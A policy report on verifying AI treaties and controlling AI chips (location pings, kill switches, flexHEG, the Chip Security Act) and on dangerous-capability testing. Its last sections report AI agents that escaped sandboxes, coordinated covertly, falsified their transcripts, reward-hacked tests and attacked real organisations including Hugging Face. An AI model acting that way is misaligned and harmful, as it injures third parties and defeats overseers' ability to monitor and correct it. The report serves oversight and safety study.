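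Checking a computation by re-running it is difficult because AI systems often give slightly different numbers when they repeat the same work. A cheat could blame a mismatch on rounding or hide messages in the differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports experiments in which the outputs matched bit for bit, without changes to the software that runs the model. The checker needed to know the hardware, the software versions, the weights and how the system had grouped its requests. The facility that does the checking would therefore hold nearly everything a thief would want, and both states would have to trust its security.

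A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for that trust, as in the warhead test. The host would prove mathematically that it ran the declared model on the declared data, without revealing either. The method works in principle, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies the computation needed to produce the proofs as the main obstacle. It describes secure areas inside chips as a fast alternative, but users have to trust the manufacturer. A Chinese inspector might not trust American chips, and an American inspector might not trust Chinese ones.

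Most of these systems do not exist yet in a form that could support a treaty. Cloud companies already sell secure chip features to customers who share machines, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that these features still fall well short of protecting against a state that physically holds the chips, though the gap is narrowing. According to the same paper, records that would let inspectors replay parts of a training run still need research. The gateway exists only as a design, although Cankaya and colleagues think a few engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Baker and colleagues say the sealed facilities and suitable network taps also still have to be built.

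Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff could probably start with much less preparation. They need little new technology, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Interviewers also learn which engineers matter most to a project, and a hostile state could use that knowledge to recruit or threaten them.

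## Remote locks and off switches in weapons, networks and AI chips

Inspectors who visit a data centre can only report what they find. Engineers could instead build some of the checking into the AI chips, and could also give a government a way to switch the chips off. The main objection to such a switch is that every control channel, meaning any route by which someone other than the operator can give a device orders, is also a route for attack. If a government can stop a company's chips against the company's wishes, so can anyone who steals the government's keys.

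This argument assumes that the channel exists, that someone can capture it, and that capturing it does harm at scale. Any of these assumptions can be false in a particular case. Some controls have no channel that could stop the device, and others are useless to a thief who cannot also reach the device. The chance of capture also depends on the harm it would do, because attackers will put far more effort into stealing a key that controls a million chips than one that controls a single chip.

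Foreign customers may object to an off switch even if nobody steals its keys, because they may distrust the government that controls it.

### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

In late 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, in some places with a single American sentry to stop the pilots from taking off. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for these weapons, called permissive action links, which prevent anyone from arming a warhead without the right code. Later models disable the weapon after several wrong guesses. Designers put the lock deep inside the warhead, so a thief would have to take the weapon apart and partly rebuild it to bypass the lock.

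On most weapons, the crew receives the code as a message and enters it at the weapon, so a spy who learnt the code could not use it from a distance. A thief with both the code and the warhead would have a usable bomb, but if there were no lock, the warhead alone would be enough. The lock therefore restrains its owner's forces without giving anyone a new way to attack.

A lock does create a new way to fail. An enemy who killed everyone with the codes, or cut their communications, could leave a whole arsenal locked when its owner wanted to retaliate. Military commanders took this risk seriously, and American missile submarines, which are hard to reach by radio, had no such locks throughout the Cold War. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the air force had set the eight-digit launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to all zeros until 1977. The air force denies this.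 If Blair was right, officers had made the lock useless because they feared being unable to open it.

### Whether to give Pakistan the locks

After the September 2001 attacks, American officials worried that terrorists or rebellious officers might seize a Pakistani nuclear weapon. David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times in 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal. The Bush administration had also considered sharing permissive action links, but decided that the law did not allow it. Under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, the United States has promised not to help non-nuclear-weapon states make nuclear weapons, and the treaty counts Pakistan as one of those states.

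Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory who had promoted the first locks, thought this was a mistake. He wanted to share the technology with any country that had the bomb, because he thought preventing unauthorised use mattered more than who owned the weapons.

Secrecy was one obstacle to sharing the locks with Pakistan. A lock that is hard to bypass has to be part of the warhead's firing system, so American engineers could not fit one without learning how Pakistan's warheads worked. If they had handed over a finished lock, Pakistani engineers might have learned something about American warheads. The United States could have explained only the general principles and left Pakistan to build its own locks, which would have revealed less but given less assurance that the locks worked.

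Locks might also have made Pakistan's weapons easier to deploy. In peacetime, Pakistan reportedly kept its warheads apart from their missiles, and perhaps partly disassembled, which protected them from theft and slowed any decision to use them. A government that trusted its electronic locks might be more willing to keep complete weapons near the front. American experience supports this worry, since locks made it easier in the 1960s to leave bombs on allied aircraft instead of withdrawing them. But Pakistan might assemble and disperse its weapons in a crisis even without locks, and they would then be more dangerous than locked ones. On balance, this seems a good reason to share the principles, but less of a reason to share hardware.

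Pakistani officials also objected because they suspected that American locks might contain a hidden kill switch, according to Sanger and Broad. A lock that only blocks arming can look the same from outside as one with a secret receiver, and the United States would not have wanted Pakistan to take one apart to check. Pakistan has since said that it developed its own code locks, but outsiders cannot verify this.

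### Telephone networks and their intruders

Wiretap access is much closer to the kind of channel that critics of AI kill switches fear. Many countries require telephone companies to let the police listen to particular calls, and a 1994 American law makes companies design their networks to allow this. The channel works remotely and can reach any subscriber, and its targets are not supposed to notice.

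The United States government had tried to extend such access to encrypted calls in 1993 with the Clipper chip. The chip scrambled conversations, and two government agencies would each keep half of a key that could unscramble them. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government gave up on the chip within a few years. Nobody is known to have stolen the keys. Clipper is therefore good evidence that customers avoid devices that somebody else holds a key to, but little evidence about whether outsiders can capture such a key.

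Attackers can capture built-in controls, as happened in Greece. From the summer of 2004 until early 2005, intruders tapped more than 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including those of the prime minister and several other ministers. They took over wiretap functions that came with the network's switching equipment. Vodafone had never used these functions and lacked the part of the system that would have shown them at work.

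A larger intrusion became public in the United States in 2024. Hackers known as Salt Typhoon, whom American officials linked to the Chinese state, had broken into at least nine telecommunications companies. The FBI and the American cybersecurity agency said the hackers had stolen call records, copied information about court-ordered surveillance, and obtained the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. A foreign intelligence service could use the surveillance information to learn which of its agents the FBI had discovered. China denied involvement.

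*Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues, explains why built-in government access would be hard to keep safe. Secure systems often delete keys after use so that a later theft exposes little, but a system with government access has to keep a way to unlock old messages. Adding that access also makes the system more complicated, which leaves more room for mistakes, and gathers valuable keys in a few places, which attracts the most capable attackers.

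These cases show that intruders can take over access that a government requires companies to provide, even at large companies with professional security teams. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody publishes a count of wiretap systems that have stayed secure, and a successful intruder may never be noticed. Salt Typhoon also stole a great deal by other routes, and the public record does not establish how much it stole through the wiretap systems.

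Neither intrusion switched anything off. The attack on Viasat, an American satellite internet company, is a better precedent for a captured off switch. On the morning Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, attackers whom Western governments identified as Russian entered the part of the network that Viasat used to manage its customers' modems, and sent commands that knocked tens of thousands of modems offline across Europe. Viasat had built this channel for maintenance, but the attackers used it as a kill switch. Thousands of German wind turbines lost their remote monitoring, and many customers needed new modems.

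### China, Nvidia and the H20

The argument reached AI chips in the summer of 2025. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's leading AI chips, had made a less powerful model, the H20, to sell in China under American export rules. On 31 July, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about what it called serious security issues. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator as saying that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology". The regulator published no technical evidence for this, and American bills on chip tracking were still proposals.

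Nvidia replied in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company denied that its chips had a kill switch and opposed adding one, which it said would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compared a chip with a built-in switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It did not object to tools such as remote wiping on a phone, because the user chooses and controls them.

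Nvidia presented Clipper as proof of its point, although the Greek and Viasat attacks would have been better examples. It also exaggerated the possible harm by listing hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and games consoles among the products that use its processors, since proposals to control AI chips mostly concern the expensive models used in data centres. Switching those off would still do enormous damage, because so much AI computing depends on Nvidia's designs.

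Nvidia's own position has a weakness. The company already issues software updates, and its chips check for its digital signature before accepting new firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware. Somebody who stole the signing keys might be able to make an update that disabled chips, though they would also have to get customers to install it. In 2022 criminals stole two of Nvidia's certificates for signing Windows software, and others soon used them to make malicious programs look like Nvidia's. Those certificates could not have approved chip firmware, but the theft shows that even Nvidia can lose a signing key. Removing the update system would be worse, because nobody could then repair flaws in the chips.

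### Finding a chip by the speed of light

The United States wants to track AI chips because smugglers take them to China despite export controls. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill of the same name by the campaign group CAIS Action Fund, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips there in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the smuggling is indisputable but its exact volume is unknown.

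Satellite navigation is a poor way to locate the chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that the signals often cannot get through data centre walls and that a smuggler can fake them. Most proposals instead rely on timing how long a chip takes to answer a message.

The check has four steps:

1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip an unpredictable number.
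2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that it alone should hold, and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the answer came from the right chip, and notes how long the round trip took.
4. It works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time.

Since the signal travels both ways, the limit is

greatest distance = speed of signal × round-trip time ÷ 2

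No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of one millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometres of the landmark. Light moves at about two-thirds of that speed in optical fibre, so the limit falls to about 100 kilometres if the signal travelled entirely through fibre. The chip is usually much closer than the limit because fibres seldom run straight and computers take time to reply.

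Suppose a chip that should be in Singapore answers a server there in 10 milliseconds. The chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, and mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres away, so even this slow reply shows that the chip is not there. Checking a chip in Hanoi is harder, because the Chinese border is less than 150 kilometres away. A reply in one millisecond would rule out China only if the signal had travelled through fibre, and a smuggler might use a radio link, whose signals travel nearly as fast as light in a vacuum. A cautious regulator would want a faster reply or other evidence.

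Advocates and researchers give different estimates of how precise the method can be, though both would be precise enough for Singapore. CAIS Action Fund estimates about 50 miles (80 kilometres), while Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET put the best case at about 20 miles (32 kilometres).

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that smugglers could pass the messages through intermediate computers. Doing so would disguise an internet address, but it cannot make a signal arrive sooner. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that interference enlarges the area where the chip might be, which would look suspicious. A busy network has the same effect, so honest customers would also sometimes fail the check.

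Stealing the chip's secret key is a more serious way to cheat. A smuggler could leave a small device in Singapore that uses the key to answer every message, while the chip itself runs in China. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that people with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose identifying each chip by tiny differences in its hardware instead. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests. A working system would have to tell apart millions of chips, whose owners might be trying to make one chip pass for another.

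### Why a ping cannot stop a chip

A location check queries a chip but does not control it. CAIS Action Fund stresses that a chip would keep computing even if it were found in the wrong country. Someone who captured the landmark servers could learn roughly where chips were, hide smuggled ones or falsely report that an honest customer's chips had disappeared. Such a report might lead officials to cut off the customer's future supplies, but it would not stop any chip already running. The worst part of the captured-switch argument therefore does not apply to location checks, because someone who captures the channel cannot use it to disable chips at scale.

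This separation between tracking chips and disabling them is technically real, but one software update could remove it. CAIS Action Fund counts it as an advantage that companies can add location checks through an update, without changing the hardware. A later update could make chips slow down or stop when they fail a check. Such a rule is called geofencing, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists it with satellite navigation and pings as one of the main approaches to verifying location. Going from tracking to disabling might then take no longer than writing, signing and installing the update.

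Some researchers have long seen location checks and remote shutdown as related. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, includes avoiding "remote shut-down by regulators" among the motives an owner might have for deceiving a location check. A regulator would still need a separate way to send the shutdown order, but the connection explains why a customer in Beijing might not be reassured by a promise that the software only measures distance.

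### What a location check still reveals

The timing method needs no information about what a chip is computing. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that the method only rules out places that are too far away, so it does not give an exact position. In principle, a server could withhold even the timing data and report only whether the chip was in a permitted country, which would come close to informational separation.

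A location accurate to 32 kilometres is not enough to aim a missile, but a register of every exported chip would reveal much more. Knowing how many chips each customer has, and in which region, would help a foreign government judge whose AI programme to sabotage and which smaller sites to examine more closely. The same register would serve enforcement as well as targeting, because it would show an export official where smuggled chips might be.

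Who holds the list therefore matters. CSET recommends a centralised system of pings, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results and a certified third party running the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Centralising responsibility would make it harder for chips to disappear when they change hands, but it would also create the kind of concentrated target that *Keys Under Doormats* warned about. CSET concludes that the system would be affordable and produce useful leads, but warns that its shortcomings have received too little attention.

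The tool Nvidia now uses collects more than the method requires. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) says the tool judges location from signal delays and telemetry, which means readings from the servers about their own condition. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips.

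According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), a program on each server collects these readings and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The program is open source, so customers can inspect it. It can only read data, so it should not be able to stop a chip, but it may disclose more about the chip's work than a ping would. CAIS Action Fund acknowledges that patterns of power use, which chip operators already monitor, could reveal when a company is training a model. Neoclouds that must send telemetry to Nvidia also no longer have the choice that Nvidia praised in 2025.

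Even a perfect location check cannot show who is using a chip. Chinese companies can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing any. In November 2026 the United States introduced separate rules on such remote access.

### The Chip Security Act

The first version of the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May of that year, would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days. It would also have required officials to study ways to check what chips were computing and "to modify the functionality" of any that buyers had acquired illegally. If the Commerce Department judged such mechanisms appropriate, it would have had to require them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objected that this could lead to chips that ran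 slowly or had a kill switch. The objection was fair, since the bill's text ruled out neither.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Chip Security Act*, records the vote as 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) described a voice vote. A week before the committee's approval, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers.

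In June Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) gives the Commerce Department a year to require mechanisms that can show whether exported data-centre chips have gone to forbidden countries. Besides pings, the department may accept regular on-site audits or a reliable company's statement that all its chips are accounted for, so a data centre without an internet connection can still comply.

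One of its clauses says that nothing in the section is to be read as directing the Commerce Department to require mechanisms "that may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as kill switches and geofencing. The text also does not direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, and it drops the 2025 order to study ways of modifying illegally acquired chips.

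The June text says the bill does not direct officials to require kill switches. That is weaker than CAIS Action Fund's claim that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. The same list preserves the department's other enforcement powers, and the text lets the department require enhanced mechanisms after a later study. A court might well read the clause as barring a kill switch among those mechanisms, but the clause does not stop a manufacturer from adding one voluntarily.

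The group's assurance about privacy is also incomplete. It says that location data would stay with companies unless they found a problem, but the June text allows the department to keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, wants to make this record compulsory, partly because inspectors could use it to verify a future AI treaty. She admits she has no legal experience, but she identifies the provision correctly. She also points out that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a smuggler might have time to move chips back before the auditors arrive.

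The industry's argument that chip tracking may be infeasible has weakened. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, later said that Nvidia staff had privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account, but its announcement about Fleet Intelligence a few weeks later makes it easier to believe him.

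On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the Act needed to enter the final defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, who said the text had changed little. Congress had not yet published or passed the bill, so the final wording of the kill-switch clause was not public. The Act was likely to become law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades.

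### Chips that enforce rules

Location checks cannot disable a smuggled chip, or prevent someone in a permitted country from using a chip to break an agreement about AI training. Researchers have therefore proposed chips that enforce rules themselves. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes one design in which a chip needs a digital licence that allows a limited amount of computing. When the licence runs out, the chip stops unless the owner obtains another.

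Licences avoid a direct command to shut down, but they are still a control channel. Someone who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences to smuggled chips. An attacker could also stop honest customers' chips without the key, by blocking new licences until the existing ones expired. Longer licences give customers more time to withstand such an attack, but they also let smugglers use chips for longer.

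The same paper describes a design with no remote channel. The manufacturer puts chips into fixed groups, and each chip communicates at full speed only with others in its group. A small group can serve ordinary customers, but it is hard to combine many groups to train a frontier model. This design has no remote switch for anyone to capture, but nobody can change the limit after the chips leave the factory, even if it turns out to be too strict or too loose.

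Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) are an attempt to keep that strength while allowing the rules to change. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate processor that would monitor how an AI chip is used and enforce rules on it, such as a limit on the amount of training. A tamper-proof enclosure would protect both the chip and the processor. The processor could show outsiders that the chip had complied with the rules without revealing the owner's model or data, so the design offers informational separation as well as enforcement.

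The ability to change the rules also makes flexHEG worth capturing. Anyone who could install a rule that blocked all computing would have a kill switch for every chip that accepted it.

| Control | What it does | What a captor gains | If the channel goes silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded lock on a warhead | Blocks arming until someone enters a code | Nothing without the warhead | The warhead stays locked |
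| Wiretap access | Copies calls to a listener | Private calls and the names of suspects | Calls continue |
| Location check | Times a chip's answer | Rough locations and the power to falsify reports | The chip runs, but nobody can verify its location |
| Renewable licence | Lets a chip run for a limited time | Free use of smuggled chips, or the power to withhold licences | Chips stop when their licences run out |
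| FlexHEG | Enforces rules that can change | The power to rewrite the rules | Depends on the rules already installed |

Petrie and colleagues want the whole system to be open source, so that rival governments could look for hidden functions. This would only partly address Pakistan's suspicions about American locks and China's about the H20, because a government also has to confirm that the chip in its data centre matches the published design, and taking a sample apart to check is slow and destroys the sample.

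The enclosure would defend against an owner who tried to remove the controls. If someone opened it, it might erase the chip's secret keys, so the chip could no longer prove that it was following the rules. An attacker could also use this mechanism to disable chips, but would have to reach each machine in person, which would be hard to do at scale.

Another defence is to require several parties to approve any new rule. Suppose each government that holds a key has a 10 per cent chance of losing it to an attacker over some period. If a single government held the only key, the attacker would have a 10 per cent chance of gaining control of the rules. If five governments held keys and any three had to sign, that chance would fall to about 0.9 per cent, and if all five had to sign, to 0.001 per cent. These figures assume that the thefts are independent. If all five governments stored their keys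 in the same flawed equipment, one attack might steal every key.

Requiring more signatures also makes it harder to act in an emergency. If each government has a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable or refusing, a rule requiring three of five signatures blocks action about 0.9 per cent of the time, while one requiring all five blocks it 41 per cent of the time. Military commanders saw the same conflict in nuclear locks, which had to prevent unauthorised use without preventing authorised use.

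A waiting period would have a similar effect. If new rules took effect only after 30 days, owners would have time to notice a malicious one and disconnect the system that delivered it. An attacker's breakout time would rise from minutes to a month. The delay would also make the system useless for stopping a rogue AI that was already causing damage, though it could still enforce a slowly changing treaty limit on training.

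FlexHEG has not yet undergone these tests in service. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that it would be technically difficult. Location checks need far less new technology, which is one reason Congress turned to them first.

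## Testing and monitoring AI models for dangerous abilities

A chip can limit how much computing a developer uses, but it cannot show whether the resulting model is dangerous. Developers and governments rely on capability evaluations for that.

Tests for dangerous abilities may themselves be useful for offense. To show that a model cannot carry out an attack, testers have to try hard to make it succeed. They end up with a set of attack tasks, software that connects the model to hacking tools, and access to a version of the model without its usual safeguards. Anyone who obtained these could use them in an attack, or use the tasks to train another model to attack. The argument is weaker if an easy test would be enough, if the materials are of little use to attackers, or if attackers cannot get them.

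### Why testers have to try hard

Completing an attack in a test shows that a model is capable of it, but a model that fails may only have needed more attempts, better tools or more time. For example, if a model succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts, a test of ten attempts would produce no successes about 60 per cent of the time, yet an attacker who tried fifty times would have a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

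Test results can also depend on how much computing the model is allowed to use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures this budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that scores on simulated network attacks kept rising up to 100 million tokens, the most the testers allowed.

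A reassuring test result also goes out of date quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. Two later models beat that trend. AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens in these tests because, without a limit, the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate the length at which they start to fail.

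Testers also remove safeguards. Companies usually put classifiers around a model, filters that detect and block dangerous requests. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, explains in an August 2026 technical report that it turns these filters off in cyber tests to estimate the most a model can do. Some tests go further and use a "helpful-only" model, without the safety training that teaches it to refuse.

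Models that are far from dangerous need less testing. In early 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks, so testers could show that they posed little threat to a company's network without an elaborate attack. As models improve, testers have more need to attempt a serious attack, and the test materials also become more useful to an attacker.

### Inside a cyber range

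AISI runs its most complex cyber tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent can attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one of them, The Last Ones, which imitates a company's network on virtual machines. The agent has Kali Linux, a free collection of security tools, and has to steal data from a protected database. An attack takes 32 steps in nine groups, including exploring the network, stealing passwords and moving from one machine to another. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours.

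In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic, which develops both models, had released Mythos Preview only to a small group of partners because of its cyber abilities.

A newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts in May. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement well. If two versions each had a slightly less than even chance of finishing an attempt, their results would still differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version was also the first model to finish AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

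The range is easier to attack than many real networks because it has no defenders and does not penalize agents for setting off alarms. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given initial access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI runs these tests on its own research systems. AI companies give it advanced models under voluntary agreements, as Country News notes, and let it switch off their classifiers. Some research does not need another attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reused results from earlier runs to study how performance improves with more computing power.

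### What a test leaves behind

Using simulated targets makes the tasks themselves much less dangerous. The machines in The Last Ones are simulated, so a stolen solution would not give anyone access to a real company's network. AISI used a standard type of agent software to connect the models to Kali Linux, which skilled attackers already have.

A range could still be valuable for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. A range that automatically records an agent's progress provides such a score. OpenAI found a small example of this effect in its own training. It asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but the agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. Training then reinforced this behaviour, although OpenAI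 had never wanted it. Somebody who wanted a model to break into computers could probably train it to do so more effectively, but they would need a capable starting model and a lot of computing power.

More realistic simulations will also be more useful to attackers. AISI is adding active defences to its ranges because models now do too well without them. An agent trained on a defended range could learn to avoid detection, which the current ranges do not reward.

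Testers could instead use proxy tasks, which measure only part of a dangerous ability. Examples include AISI's capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in one system to retrieve a hidden piece of data (the flag). Proxy tasks are less useful to a thief than a complete attack, but they are also less informative. If a model completed each step of a 32-step attack 96 per cent of the time, it would finish the whole attack 27 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent per step, it would finish 52 per cent of the time. A proxy that tested single steps would show almost no change, even though the chance of a complete attack had nearly doubled. Real steps differ in difficulty and agents can retry them, but small improvements per step can still greatly increase the chance of a complete attack.

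Restricting access protects the model without safeguards, which is the most dangerous item left after a test, but this protection depends on everyone who has access, including contractors. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, reported that Anthropic was investigating a claim that outsiders had reached Mythos Preview through a vendor's systems within days of its limited release. The claim concerned a model that Anthropic had given to partners, not a test version without safeguards, but testing also relies on vendors and so has the same weakness.

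Publishing results without methods is the easiest precaution. An attacker who reads that Mythos Preview finished the test The Last Ones three times learns which model to want, but not how to attack anything. However, outsiders cannot repeat the test without the methods. The paper and code for ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit software flaws, are public. This gives attackers something to study, and it also made the test less reliable, because OpenAI's agents read the paper and code during a test and worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks.

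### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

During that ExploitGym test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It was the most serious incident of the year. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards and put the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access.

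The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They exploited previously unknown flaws in an internal service to reach the internet, and from there they entered parts of Hugging Face's systems. They also used the service to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a colleague from another research group to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

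Accounts of the agents' aim differ. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of starting the message board, and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents claimed in their messages that this program would reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

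The investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices and relied on "often-unreliable" AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. But the investigators saw the transcripts without redactions, so their report is a much stronger check than a review of the company's own summary.

OpenAI missed several warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. One of its teams noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym test but decided they did not have to stop the test. In early July the agents' activity brought down the internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days. Hugging Face announced the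 intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not connected them to these tests. When it later ran them on the records, it found that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Such monitors need trustworthy records, and the agents had tried to falsify theirs. Wijk and colleagues found small false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they checked.

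It also took OpenAI ten days to stop the model, even though the company controlled all the machines involved. It began halting the tests on 19 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the model's family and locked away the weights. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

OpenAI has since separated its sandboxes more strictly from each other and from the internet. It now requires reasoning monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the incident, uses tools in training or tests. OpenAI expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training its models to stop and report when a task is impossible.

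### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cyber test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. That is about one run in 23,500, so a small sample of transcripts would almost certainly have missed the incidents.

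All three incidents involved test networks from Irregular, a company that builds and helps run such tests. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access. The connection was open because the two companies had misunderstood each other, and neither had checked it. The models had their safety training but not the classifiers that protect Anthropic's public products.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

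- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of a fictional one in the test. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs its written reasoning eventually recognised the company as real, but it continued.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Its reasoning noted early on that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that everything was simulated.
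- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped when it found evidence that the target was real.

Anthropic sees a possible improvement from older to newer models, but three different tests are not enough to establish one. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed the intrusions, so the harm might have gone undiscovered if Anthropic had not looked.

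Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on vendors. It thinks clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have helped.

Other companies may have had similar problems. Centers (2026), in *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies*, also mentions Meta in connection with Irregular's tests. The article is weak evidence on its own because it appeared in Blaze Media, a partisan outlet. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones.

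### AISI's open connection

AISI also had an incident that month, but it had connected its agents to the internet deliberately. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI wanted to imitate what a capable human attacker could do, and the agents needed to download tools. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs across seven models, with the companies' classifiers switched off.

In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

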